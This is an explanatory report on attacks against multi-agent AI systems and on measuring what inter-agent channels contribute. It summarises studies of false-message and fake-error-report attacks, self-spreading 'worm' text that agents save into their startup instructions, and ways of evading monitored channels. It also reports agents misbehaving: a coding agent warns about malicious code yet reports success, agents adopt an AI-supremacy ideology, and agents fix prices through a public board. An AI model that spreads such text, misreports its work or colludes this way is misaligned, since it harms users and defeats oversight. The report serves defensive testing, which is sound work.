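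The eight topologies were a chain, a ring, a star, a hierarchy, a hybrid, a mesh and two random networks. Each had five to seven agents, and the number of channels ranged from 4 in the chain to about 22 in one of the random networks. The five open-weight models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the largest had 27 billion parameters.

In customer service, the attacks' average success rate was about 35 per cent in the chain and 10 per cent in the mesh. A false message is less likely to be contradicted in a chain, because an agent in a mesh may also hear the truth from another agent. What the agents know also matters. In the debate, where every agent could see the question, the highest average for any topology was only 7 per cent.

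The danger was also unevenly spread within each system. In customer service, the top 20 per cent of channels accounted for 59 per cent of the successful attacks. This figure probably overstates the concentration somewhat, because Li and colleagues ranked the channels by the same results they then added up, and a channel can reach the top partly by luck. Each channel faced at most 20 cases, and fewer where the system made mistakes even without an attack, as when one Llama model got only 8 of the 20 right in the hierarchy. If 7 of 20 attacks on a channel succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 59 per cent.

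These models were small, and stronger ones may do better. But the attack used false information rather than instructions, so a model that never follows hostile instructions could still accept a false database report if it had no other source to check it against.

### Predicting which channels matter

Li and colleagues also wanted to find the critical channels without attacking anything. Their tool, MESA, gives each channel a score based on eight features. Six come from the map of channels:

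- Three raise the score: the share of the shortest paths between agents that use the channel, the lack of a short alternative route, and the lack of any alternative route.
- Three lower it: how well connected the two agents are, how many channels leave the sender, and how many enter the receiver. More connections give agents more chances to compare what they hear.

The other two features come from running ordinary tasks. The removal probe takes the channel away and measures how much accuracy falls, which shows whether the work relies on having the channel. The masking probe keeps the channel but replaces its messages with filler that contains no information, so the loss of accuracy shows whether the work relies on the messages' content.

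MESA converts each feature to a rank between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most dangerous, and takes a plain average:

MESA(*c*) = (*r*₁(*c*) + *r*₂(*c*) + … + *r*₈(*c*)) / 8

Weights fitted to real attack results did no better than this average on systems they had not been fitted to. The table shows the share of successful customer-service attacks that entered through the channels each method picked.

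| How the channels were picked | Top 10% of channels | Top 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| By the six map features | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| By the full MESA score | 33.9% | 42.9% |

(Random picks do better than 10 and 20 per cent because Li and colleagues round up to a whole channel. In a chain with four channels, "10 per cent" means one of the four.)

A map of the system is therefore almost useless for this purpose by itself. Nearly all the improvement comes from the two probes. Adding removal to the map features raised the share at the 20 per cent level by 14.3 percentage points, and adding masking to them raised it by 19.4. The best possible ranking, which uses the attack results themselves, would have covered 39.6 per cent at the 10 per cent level, and the full score came fairly close to that.

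Probing takes at least as many runs as one round of attacks, though, because each probe, like the attack, needs a run for every channel and task. The help desk has only three channels, so attacking all three would be simpler. The score is more useful when an organisation is concerned about many kinds of attack, since it can run the probes once and use the ranking to decide where to try each attack first.

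The score is also of little use when agents share most of their information. In the software task it beat random picks by only 1.2 percentage points, and in the two random networks it was barely related to the attack results. It did carry over to different orchestration software. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a widely used framework, the scores correlated with the new attack results at 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for another.

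Both probes measure how much the work depends on a channel, so a channel with a high score is valuable as well as dangerous. The ranking therefore helps identify which channels to guard, but it is a poor basis for deciding which to close.

### Watching the channels with the highest scores

To test whether the ranking is useful for defence, Li and colleagues placed a detector on selected channels. The detector compares each message with the information the receiving agent has from other sources. If the two conflict, the detector replaces the message with a neutral placeholder and the task continues. They tested this on customer service tasks with two models and five topologies.

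| Channels watched | Attacks prevented | Clean-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, picked by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| 20%, picked at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 40%, picked by MESA | 33.1% | 92.0% |
| 40%, picked at random | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring a well-chosen fifth of the channels prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with better accuracy and less than a quarter of the detector calls. It still lowers accuracy on ordinary work, because the detector wrongly flags about 14 per cent of harmless messages, and these errors do more damage on the channels that matter most.

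The size of the advantage is uncertain. With only ten combinations of model and topology, the 95 per cent interval for MESA's 32.2 per cent runs from 21 to 44 per cent, and the interval for random placement runs from 0 to 29 per cent. The detector also let through about two thirds of attacks even when it monitored every channel, a weakness that choosing different channels cannot fix.

The result is much weaker if the attacker knows which channels are protected. In a further test, the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew the ranking but not the defender's choice aimed at the same top channels the defender was protecting, while one who knew the choice corrupted the next three in the ranking. The averages below cover chains, rings and stars, which have few alternative routes.

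| How the defender chose two channels | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker also knows how the defender chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% succeed | 58.3% succeed |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two at random from all | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Against an informed attacker, always protecting the top two was slightly worse than choosing at random, and in the worst case 97 per cent of attacks succeeded. Changing the protected pair for each run helped a little, because the attacker knew how the pair was chosen but not which pair it was. The low rates in the middle column were probably calculated on the assumption that protection always works, since they are hard to reconcile with a detector that stops a third of attacks.

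An organisation should also keep its ranking confidential. An attacker who could corrupt two channels succeeded 48 per cent of the time when it chose the two with the highest scores and 35 per cent of the time when it chose at random.

### Channels that outsiders can reach

In the tests so far, the attacker could corrupt any channel. Li and colleagues then sorted the customer-service channels into four exposure tiers, based on which agent sends the messages.

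| Tier | Sending agent | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The one that talks to customers | To write to the company |
| Tool, low barrier | Database agent | To edit records that users control |
| Tool, high barrier | Policy agent | To edit the company's own reference documents |
| Internal | Supervisor, manager or transaction agent | To take over an agent or intercept its messages |

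Attacks through the internal channels did the most damage, succeeding about 70 per cent of the time in the ring, but these channels are the hardest to reach. Attacks through the direct and low-barrier channels succeeded between 5 and 18 per cent of the time. The database channel was more dangerous than the customer channel, because other agents treated database reports as facts and were more sceptical of what customers wrote. An outsider who can get false text into a record may therefore have more success than one who argues with the intake agent.

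A decision needs both numbers. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of reaching an internal channel in a given year, and the attack then succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The combined probability is 0.7 per cent. A direct channel that half of all serious attackers would reach, with a success rate of 10 per cent, comes to 5 per cent. (The chances of reaching the channels are invented.)

Guarding a channel helps less when the attacker can use only reachable channels. Under that limit, protecting the most critical channel lowered the attack success rate from 16.3 to 10.4 per cent in the star and from 5 to 3 per cent in the chain, but made no difference in the ring, the hybrid or the mesh.

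The tiers show where an attacker can place content directly. But an outsider's text can move beyond the channel where it entered, as happened with Costello's ticket, so an organisation also needs to know how easily hostile content passes from one agent to the next.

### How a colleague's report lowers an agent's guard

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested attacks on the AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT frameworks, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The attacks disguised hostile content as an error report. When an agent opened a web page or file, it found a message claiming that the file could be read only by running it. The agent reported this to the orchestrator as an ordinary problem, and the orchestrator assigned it to the agent that runs code.

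When the content came from a web page, the systems ran the malicious code 45 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Averages for individual models ranged from 49 to 77 per cent. Ordinary prompt injection, which plants instructions instead of a false error, succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time.

The contrast is sharpest for GPT-4o, which never ran the malicious code when a user asked directly but ran it 58 to 90 per cent of the time in the web attack. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. Every agent trusted the other agents' reports, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem.

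These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between the two kinds of attack is more likely to last, and the 2026 delegation experiments in the previous section found a similar gap in newer models. Because of this gap, testing one agent with planted instructions can show a failure rate near zero in a system that fails half the time.

### When a rate of 100 per cent means less than it seems

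Links between agents from different suppliers allow further attacks. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on the official sample system for the A2A protocol, in which a host agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash passes tasks to three remote agents. They adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance. Two attacks misuse agent cards, either by imitating a genuine agent's card or by leaving some of an agent's abilities off its card. Two others tie up the system with tasks that never finish. The last two go through the host, one to make a remote agent fetch internal data for an outsider and the other to send a user a file containing a script.

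Five of the six attacks succeeded every time in all three settings, and card imitation succeeded about 82 per cent of the time on average across five models. But success meant something different for each attack. For the script attack, it meant that a file with harmless marker text reached the client agent, whether or not a browser would then have run anything. For card imitation, an agent had to pick the genuine card out of eleven near-identical ones. This was a very hard task, and the models did slightly better than random guessing, which would be wrong 91 per cent of the time.

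A rate of 100 per cent probably means that the sample system has no check at that point, so these rates are useful as a list of checks to add. With NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a general-purpose filter, placed between the user and the system, the request for internal data still succeeded 23 to 48 per cent of the time, and the script 91 to 94 per cent.

### From one agent to the whole system

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how one false claim spreads through a team of agents. They planted an outdated but plausible notice in one agent's instructions and tracked which other agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks they tried, every agent eventually relied on the notice, including in systems where some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

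They describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. Then:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* × *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over every agent *j* with a channel to agent *i*. Here *β* is the probability that the claim passes over one channel in one round, and *δ* is the probability that an agent that believes the claim drops it. The first part of the equation covers agents that already believe the claim and keep believing it. The second covers agents that do not yet believe it. It treats the channels as alternative routes, so an agent comes to believe the claim if the claim passes over at least one of them.

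Fitting the equation to the observed spread gave a *β* of 0.92 in chains, 0.67 in stars and 0.37 in meshes. *δ* was never above 0.025, meaning that agents hardly ever corrected themselves. The low *β* in meshes offered little protection because an agent there hears the claim from several neighbours. If four neighbours already believe it, the probability that a fifth agent adopts it in the next round is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 per cent. The claim eventually reached 98 per cent of the agents in the mesh.

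Li and colleagues found the mesh the safest topology, which seems to conflict with the result from Xie and colleagues, probably because the attacker controlled different things in the two tests. In the MESA test, one channel carried a false message, but the other agents still had the correct information and could share it. In the test by Xie and colleagues, one agent believed the falsehood and told all the others, who may have had no correct information to counter it. A mesh therefore helps against a false message when other agents have the right information, but can spread the message faster when none of them do.

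How far a false claim spreads also depends on which agent it starts from. In a star network built with LangGraph, a false claim planted in the supervisor reached the whole system every time, but one planted in a worker reached 9.7 per cent. In CrewAI the figures were 100 and 15.9 per cent. Testing only the workers would make such a system look safer than it is.

A low success rate in testing may mean only that the attack was crude. When Xie and colleagues sent an undisguised false claim into AutoGen, it corrupted the final result at most 5 per cent of the time. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

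### Text that copies itself

Some hostile text contains instructions for each agent to pass it on. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents that can message one another. They counted a success only if the victim saved the text in its startup instructions, acted on it after a restart and then passed it to others. They ran 50 trials for each combination of three delivery methods, three harmful actions and five models, or 2,250 in total.

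The attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent for MiniMax M2.5. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time when delivered through a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, compared with 55 per cent through a direct message and 51 per cent through a web page.

The method of delivery also affected how far the attack travelled. In chains of up to five steps, each step succeeded 96 per cent of the time with the add-on, 86 per cent with the web page and 74 per cent with the message. An add-on or web page reaches every agent unchanged, but each agent rewrites a message before passing it on, so the wording gradually becomes vaguer and less commanding. A channel that carries only an agent's own words is therefore somewhat safer than one that carries files or links.

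*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance. In one experiment, the researchers instructed one agent in a team of six coding agents to spread an idea. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread in most of the models tested. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted either kind of idea when the instructed agent could write to only one other agent, so the idea needed two steps to reach the rest. However, the researchers had developed the hostile text for a fully connected team, and text written for the two-step layout might spread better.

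In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept their files but not their memory of the conversation. This time the researchers used text that also made agents carry out an action, such as running an unknown script. Most infected agents saved the text in the file that OpenClaw-style agents load as part of their basic instructions, and these agents infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. Agents that saved it in another file infected the next agent only 17 per cent of the time. When they failed to, it was usually because they never acted on the text after their memory was cleared. It is therefore better to restrict an agent's permission to edit its own instructions than its permission to take notes.

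Simple measures helped a great deal in both studies. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, even to new text developed to get around the warning. Agents with a job were also less susceptible than idle ones. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox stopped their attack completely, but none of the public configurations they observed had the necessary controls switched on.

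Success in a laboratory also does not show that such text is spreading in practice. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread it but no evidence that any was very successful. In their simulation of such a network, the purely verbal attacks failed.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

Anthropic publishes the success rates of prompt injection attacks in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models, and some of these rates are now very low. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time in coding, compared with 2.09 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in the same card that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt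 injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

These rates are far below the 40 to 84 per cent in the AgentWorm trials, and better models are surely part of the reason. But the tests also measure different things. System cards mostly test whether an agent follows hostile text that it reads, while the experiments on spread test whether one agent follows another's instructions or accepts its false report. More capable models are also not always more resistant. Papadopoulos and colleagues found GPT-5.4 about as susceptible to their action-carrying text as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

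An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. An organisation should look up the rate for the kind of work its exposed agent does, not the best figure in the card.

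Those results also show that attempts are not independent. If they were, at least one of 200 attempts, each with a 17.8 per cent chance of success, would almost certainly succeed. More likely, some situations are easy to attack, while in others the attacker fails whatever they try. The AgentWorm trials show the same pattern over up to three attempts.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Three independent attempts would give |
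|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

Part of the shortfall arises because the attack retried only when it failed to get into the startup instructions, not when it failed later. Even so, extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate will tend to overstate the effect of repeated attempts. It is better to let the test attacker try as often as a real one could.

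### What a test should record

An organisation that tests its own channels should first write down exactly what it tested. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fixing and reporting the model, its settings, the agents' instructions, their tools and the random seeds, so that others can repeat the test. The organisation should also list which other channels were open during the test.

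Testers then need to record how each attack unfolds as well as its result. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) links evidence of what happened where the attack entered, how it spread, and how it affected the task. In the AgentWorm trials, Kimi K2.5 passed on the hostile text in 55 per cent of trials and acted on it in 48 per cent, so a tester who looked only for harmful actions would have missed some agents that were spreading the attack.

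| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Where the content entered, and what an outsider would need to put it there | Keeps exposure separate from criticality |
| The kind of content: instruction, false fact, false error report or file | Rates for one kind say little about another |
| How many attempts the attacker had, and what they knew about the defences | Both can change the rate several times over |
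| Which agents accepted the content, saved it, passed it on or acted on it | Shows which channel to guard, and what to clean up afterwards |
| What counted as success, decided before the test | A marker reaching an agent is not the same as money leaving an account |
| The same attacks with the channel closed | Needed to calculate the marginal risk |
| Ordinary tasks, with and without the defence | A defence can stop attacks by stopping the work |

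The last row is easy to neglect. Xie and colleagues tested one defence that kept the false claim out of the final result 79 per cent of the time but delivered a usable, uncorrupted result only 11 per cent of the time, because it usually blocked the task as well. Their own defence splits messages into separate claims, checks them and sends back the false ones. Its fastest version kept the false claim out 89 per cent of the time and delivered a usable, uncorrupted result 88 per cent of the time. That version used about two thirds more computing per successful task than asking agents to check their own work.

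Every success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. If 40 of 200 attacks on the help desk's direct channel succeeded, the measured rate would be 20 per cent, the same as the invented figure in the earlier calculation. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 15 to 26 per cent, which puts the expected annual loss from that channel alone between roughly $7,000 and $13,000. If none of the 200 succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

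Small changes take far more testing to detect than large ones. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* suggests running security tests automatically on every new version and rejecting any version whose attack success rate rises by more than, say, 2 percentage points on any route. To reliably tell a rate of 12 per cent from one of 10, a tester needs about 3,800 attacks on each version. A team that can run only a few hundred should set a higher limit, or it will mostly be reacting to chance variation.

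The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 appeared on September 1, less than three months after the one for Fable 5. An organisation that always moves to its vendor's newest model will have to repeat its tests several times a year, even if its channels stay the same.

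## Measuring what a channel contributes to the work

An organisation can attack a channel to estimate the risk of keeping it open, but it also needs to know what it would lose by closing it. The removal and masking probes that Li and colleagues used to predict dangerous channels can measure this loss too. A fall in accuracy after a channel closes is hard to interpret by itself, because the messages may have carried something the receiving agent needed, or the exchange may only have given the model more computing time.

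### Five runs of the same tasks

Running the same tasks in several versions of the system distinguishes between these explanations. The table gives invented results for a test of the help desk's direct channel from the intake agent to the records agent, using 500 ordinary tickets.

| Version of the system | Tickets handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Channel open | 88% |
| Channel closed, nothing else changed | 82% |
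| Channel closed, with the computing it used given to the remaining agents | 84% |
| Channel open, every message blank | 81% |
| One agent holding all the tools, with the same total computing | 90% |

The organisation would lose 6 percentage points by closing the channel but regain 2 by giving the spare computing to the other agents, for a net loss of 4 points.

Replacing the messages with blank ones lowers the score from 88 to 81, so their content is worth 7 points. The score of 81 is also 3 points below the 84 the system gets with the channel closed and an equal budget, perhaps because the records agent wastes effort on empty requests. The channel's net contribution is therefore 7 − 3 = 4 points, which matches the direct comparison of 88 with 84.

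Comparing the system with a single agent shows whether dividing the work improves accuracy. The single agent must have all the tools, or the comparison will measure the effect of the missing tools instead. Here dividing the work lowers accuracy by 2 points, which the organisation might accept for other reasons.

The organisation can convert the channel's contribution into money to compare it with the risk. If the help desk receives 20,000 tickets a year, 4 percentage points is 800 tickets. If staff spend 15 minutes on each ticket the agents fail to handle, at $40 an hour, the channel saves 200 hours, or $8,000, a year. This estimate treats all failures alike, but a wrong edit may cost far more than a ticket left for staff, so testers should count the two separately.

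Using the same tickets in every version makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose adding the channel fixes 7 per cent of tickets that would otherwise fail and causes 3 per cent to fail that would otherwise succeed, with both figures measured as shares of all tickets. A tester would need about 490 tickets to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A test that closes a channel also has to close other routes the same information could take. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents used a private channel to fix prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. A test that closes the message link but leaves a shared store open may find no loss because the agents passed the information through the store.

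### Why unequal budgets mislead

Many studies compare a team of agents with one model answering once. Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds make about 15 model calls, so the team might do better only because it uses more computation.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies to see how much this matters. In one of them, a single answer was correct 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. But a majority vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating was correct 74.7 per cent of the time. The debate looked helpful compared with a single answer, but the agents would have done better to vote without debating.

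Nine studies compared teams with both a single answer and several independent answers from the same model. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against several independent answers. This shows how easily a weak baseline can produce a gain. The figures do not show how often links between agents help in general, because most of those 53 advantages over a single answer were small enough to be chance, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

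The number of independent answers that would cost as much as a debate is easy to calculate. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest answers, it is:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used when a model answers once. The first term counts the agents' own answers, and the second counts their reading of one another's answers. For five agents, three rounds and an *r* of 0.2, the total is 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 23. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate of this size used about 22 times as many tokens as a single answer.

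The versions with and without a channel need not have exactly the same computing budget. A comparison can show that the channel helps only if the version without it has at least as much computing. If that version does equally well with less computing, that is enough to show that the channel does not help.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well when given the same amount of compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) points out that an agent writes its message from what it already has, so the message cannot contain more information about the answer than the sender's full context did. One agent that saw everything and used it perfectly would do at least as well as a team passing summaries.

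Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Each had the same budget of *thinking tokens*, which covers reasoning but not prompts or final answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and the best team design 38.0. With only 100, the team led by 37.0 to 29.0, but Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

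Setting equal token limits did not make token use equal. Under the same limit, Gemini models produced much less visible reasoning in a single call than across a team's several calls. Testers should therefore record the tokens used as well as the limit.

Two exceptions to the argument matter in real deployments. Models use long or cluttered material imperfectly, so a team that filters it may do better than one agent that reads it all. An organisation also may not want any agent to see everything. At the help desk, giving the intake agent more computing does not give it permission to edit a record.

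### Blank messages and messages from another task

Replacing a message with a blank removes its content but also gives the receiver an unusual input. A message from another task looks normal but has the wrong content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, substituted messages from other tasks to divide a channel's effect into two parts. They studied latent channels, which pass a model's internal numerical state instead of text, but the method also works for text.

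| Model and task | No message to a message from another problem | From there to the real message | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −6.17 points | +5.17 points | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +3.96 points | −2.29 points | +1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder mathematics | +8.33 points | +6.67 points | +15.00 |

In the first row, the benefit of the messages' content offset the harm from receiving any message, so the channel seems to have almost no effect. In the last row, more than half of the gain appeared even when the message was about a different problem. The tests on school mathematics used only 100 and 60 problems, so the exact values are uncertain. Zhang and Emu also compare the sender's message with one that the receiver generates for itself using the same amount of compute, which tests whether the work needs a second agent.

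*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), which examines when an agent can skip another's message, found a similar pattern. Changes to the input that added no information specific to the question, such as reordering the answer options or supplying a message about another question, produced a median of 76 per cent of the gain from real messages. The real and substitute messages changed the answers to different questions, so the remaining 24 per cent may understate what the content contributed.

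A message borrowed from another task can also mislead the receiver. In *LatBridge* (2026), another latent system, replacing the message content with content from a different problem cut accuracy on mathematics from 22.7 to 0.4 per cent for one family of models. A drop this large shows that the receiver relies on the channel, but it may overstate how much accuracy would fall if the channel were closed. Testing with both blank and borrowed messages guards against this. Both tests belong in a test copy of the system, since a borrowed request could make the help desk's records agent edit the wrong customer's record.

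An agent can respond to messages without benefiting much from them. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), two small trained agents moved around a grid that both could see in full. One agent moved right 38 per cent of the time after one message and 29 per cent after another, so it was reacting to the messages. But setting every message to zero lowered the success rate only from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent. When the agents could see only part of the grid, the same change lowered it by 1.6 points.

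To find out whether a narrower channel would be enough, a tester should change one thing at a time. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison that replaced a latent message with text and also cut the text to its last 128 tokens. The truncated text version scored 85.5 per cent on school mathematics, while a system that used full text throughout scored 92.3 per cent, so the comparison did not show that text itself was worse.

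### Which kinds of work benefit

The broadest comparison of team designs is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, whose revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
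- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages and then reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents.

The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each kind of task and how far above or below that rate the best and worst teams scored.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
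|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

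Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. The crafting game has to be played step by step. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

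Even in financial analysis, the orchestrator and its channels added the smaller part of the gain, since the independent team improved on the single agent by 57 per cent with no messages between its workers. On web tasks, the independent team did much worse than a single agent, while the decentralised team did slightly better than one. Some of that difference may come from the crude way the independent team joined its outputs.

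The teams probably used more compute than the single agent. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but centralised and decentralised teams had only about a third as many successes per token as the single agent, with nearly the same overall success rate, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams' losses are therefore convincing, since they lost despite the extra tokens, but those tokens may explain part of their gains.

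Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This rule of thumb is useful but has exceptions in both directions. A decentralised team still helped a little on office tasks, where a single agent's success rate was well above the threshold, and a centralised team did badly on command-line tasks, where the rate was below it. The threshold comes from only six benchmarks and from models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that are now old. Stronger models will pass 45 per cent on more tasks, so an organisation should remeasure its single-agent baseline when it changes models.

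Channels between agents should help most when each agent knows something the others do not, but only if the agents share it. A *hidden profile* task tests whether they do. All the agents get facts that favour the wrong option, and each also gets some private facts that favour the right one. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions per model, in groups of four. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

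The small model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment did worse still. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time. Five agents with the evidence split among them were right 18.2 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and did better (24.8 per cent) when they received irrelevant messages instead. The channels carried the group's mistake more effectively than its evidence. When all five agents favoured the wrong option, an agent changed its answer 4 per cent of the time after real messages and 63 per cent after irrelevant ones.

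### Large teams

Anthropic found that large groups of agents did well at finding software vulnerabilities, work that divides easily. Researchers gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search, with a separate agent to judge their findings. The group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million.

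The group used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability and the separate agents used about 310,000, but only the group was free to search anywhere. About half of the group's finds were outside the directories the separate agents searched, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within those directories. A fairer test of the forum would have let the separate agents search anywhere too. The two methods found 12 vulnerabilities in common, and the separate agents found 9 that the group missed.

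Groups did much worse when agents had to build on each other's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create an online fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad, whether the agents organised themselves, had assigned roles or took orders from a "CEO" agent. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few into the shared project. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its changes. Better models may make links between agents more useful, or may learn to work without them.

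The largest team in these studies, 1,000 agents at Anthropic, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours (Martin et al., *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the first such proof, two months earlier, took 11 days.

The researchers asked a team of one lead and 999 helpers to prove 60 statements. The lead divided and assigned the work. The agents used a shared Postgres database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and they submitted proofs to a common code repository, where a program checked each one. In early attempts at the first proof, agents had lost track of what others had done. A specialised platform solved that problem the first time, and the database replaced it in the new run.

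If every agent could read and write the whole database, it created 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 directed channels. The researchers left the team free to communicate and controlled what it could do:

- Each agent ran in its own sandbox without internet access. A gateway was its only connection to the model, the database and the repository.
- A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.
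- A separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions afterwards.

This arrangement suited a job in which no outsider could write to the agents. It would be riskier at a help desk, where hostile text could enter the database through a ticket.

The work was also unusually well suited to a large team, because it divided into parts and the proof checker caught false results before other agents could build on them. The run used a third as many output tokens as the first proof, but it also used a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier work, so the reduction does not measure how much the shared database contributed. Martin and colleagues call it a toy experiment.

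For ordinary work, the best team is usually much smaller. Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns, and that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each has too little left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, although total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

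### Removing channels without losing accuracy

Researchers first removed channels mainly to save money. *Cut the Crap* (2024) introduced AgentPrune, which looks for a sparser pattern of links that performs as well as the full one. It represents a discussion as a graph, with links between agents within a round and links that carry history from one round to the next. It learns which links matter, prunes the rest in one step and runs the system with the remaining links.

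Later methods make the decision more often. *TodyComm* (2026) learns which agents should communicate as a discussion proceeds. Adding links in random order instead of the learned order lowered accuracy at every attack rate tested. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* goes further and considers skipping individual messages.

Saving tokens does not necessarily reduce the attack surface. A link that AgentPrune removes can stay closed, but a system that chooses links afresh for each task may send fewer messages while keeping every channel available, and an attacker may be able to influence which links it chooses.

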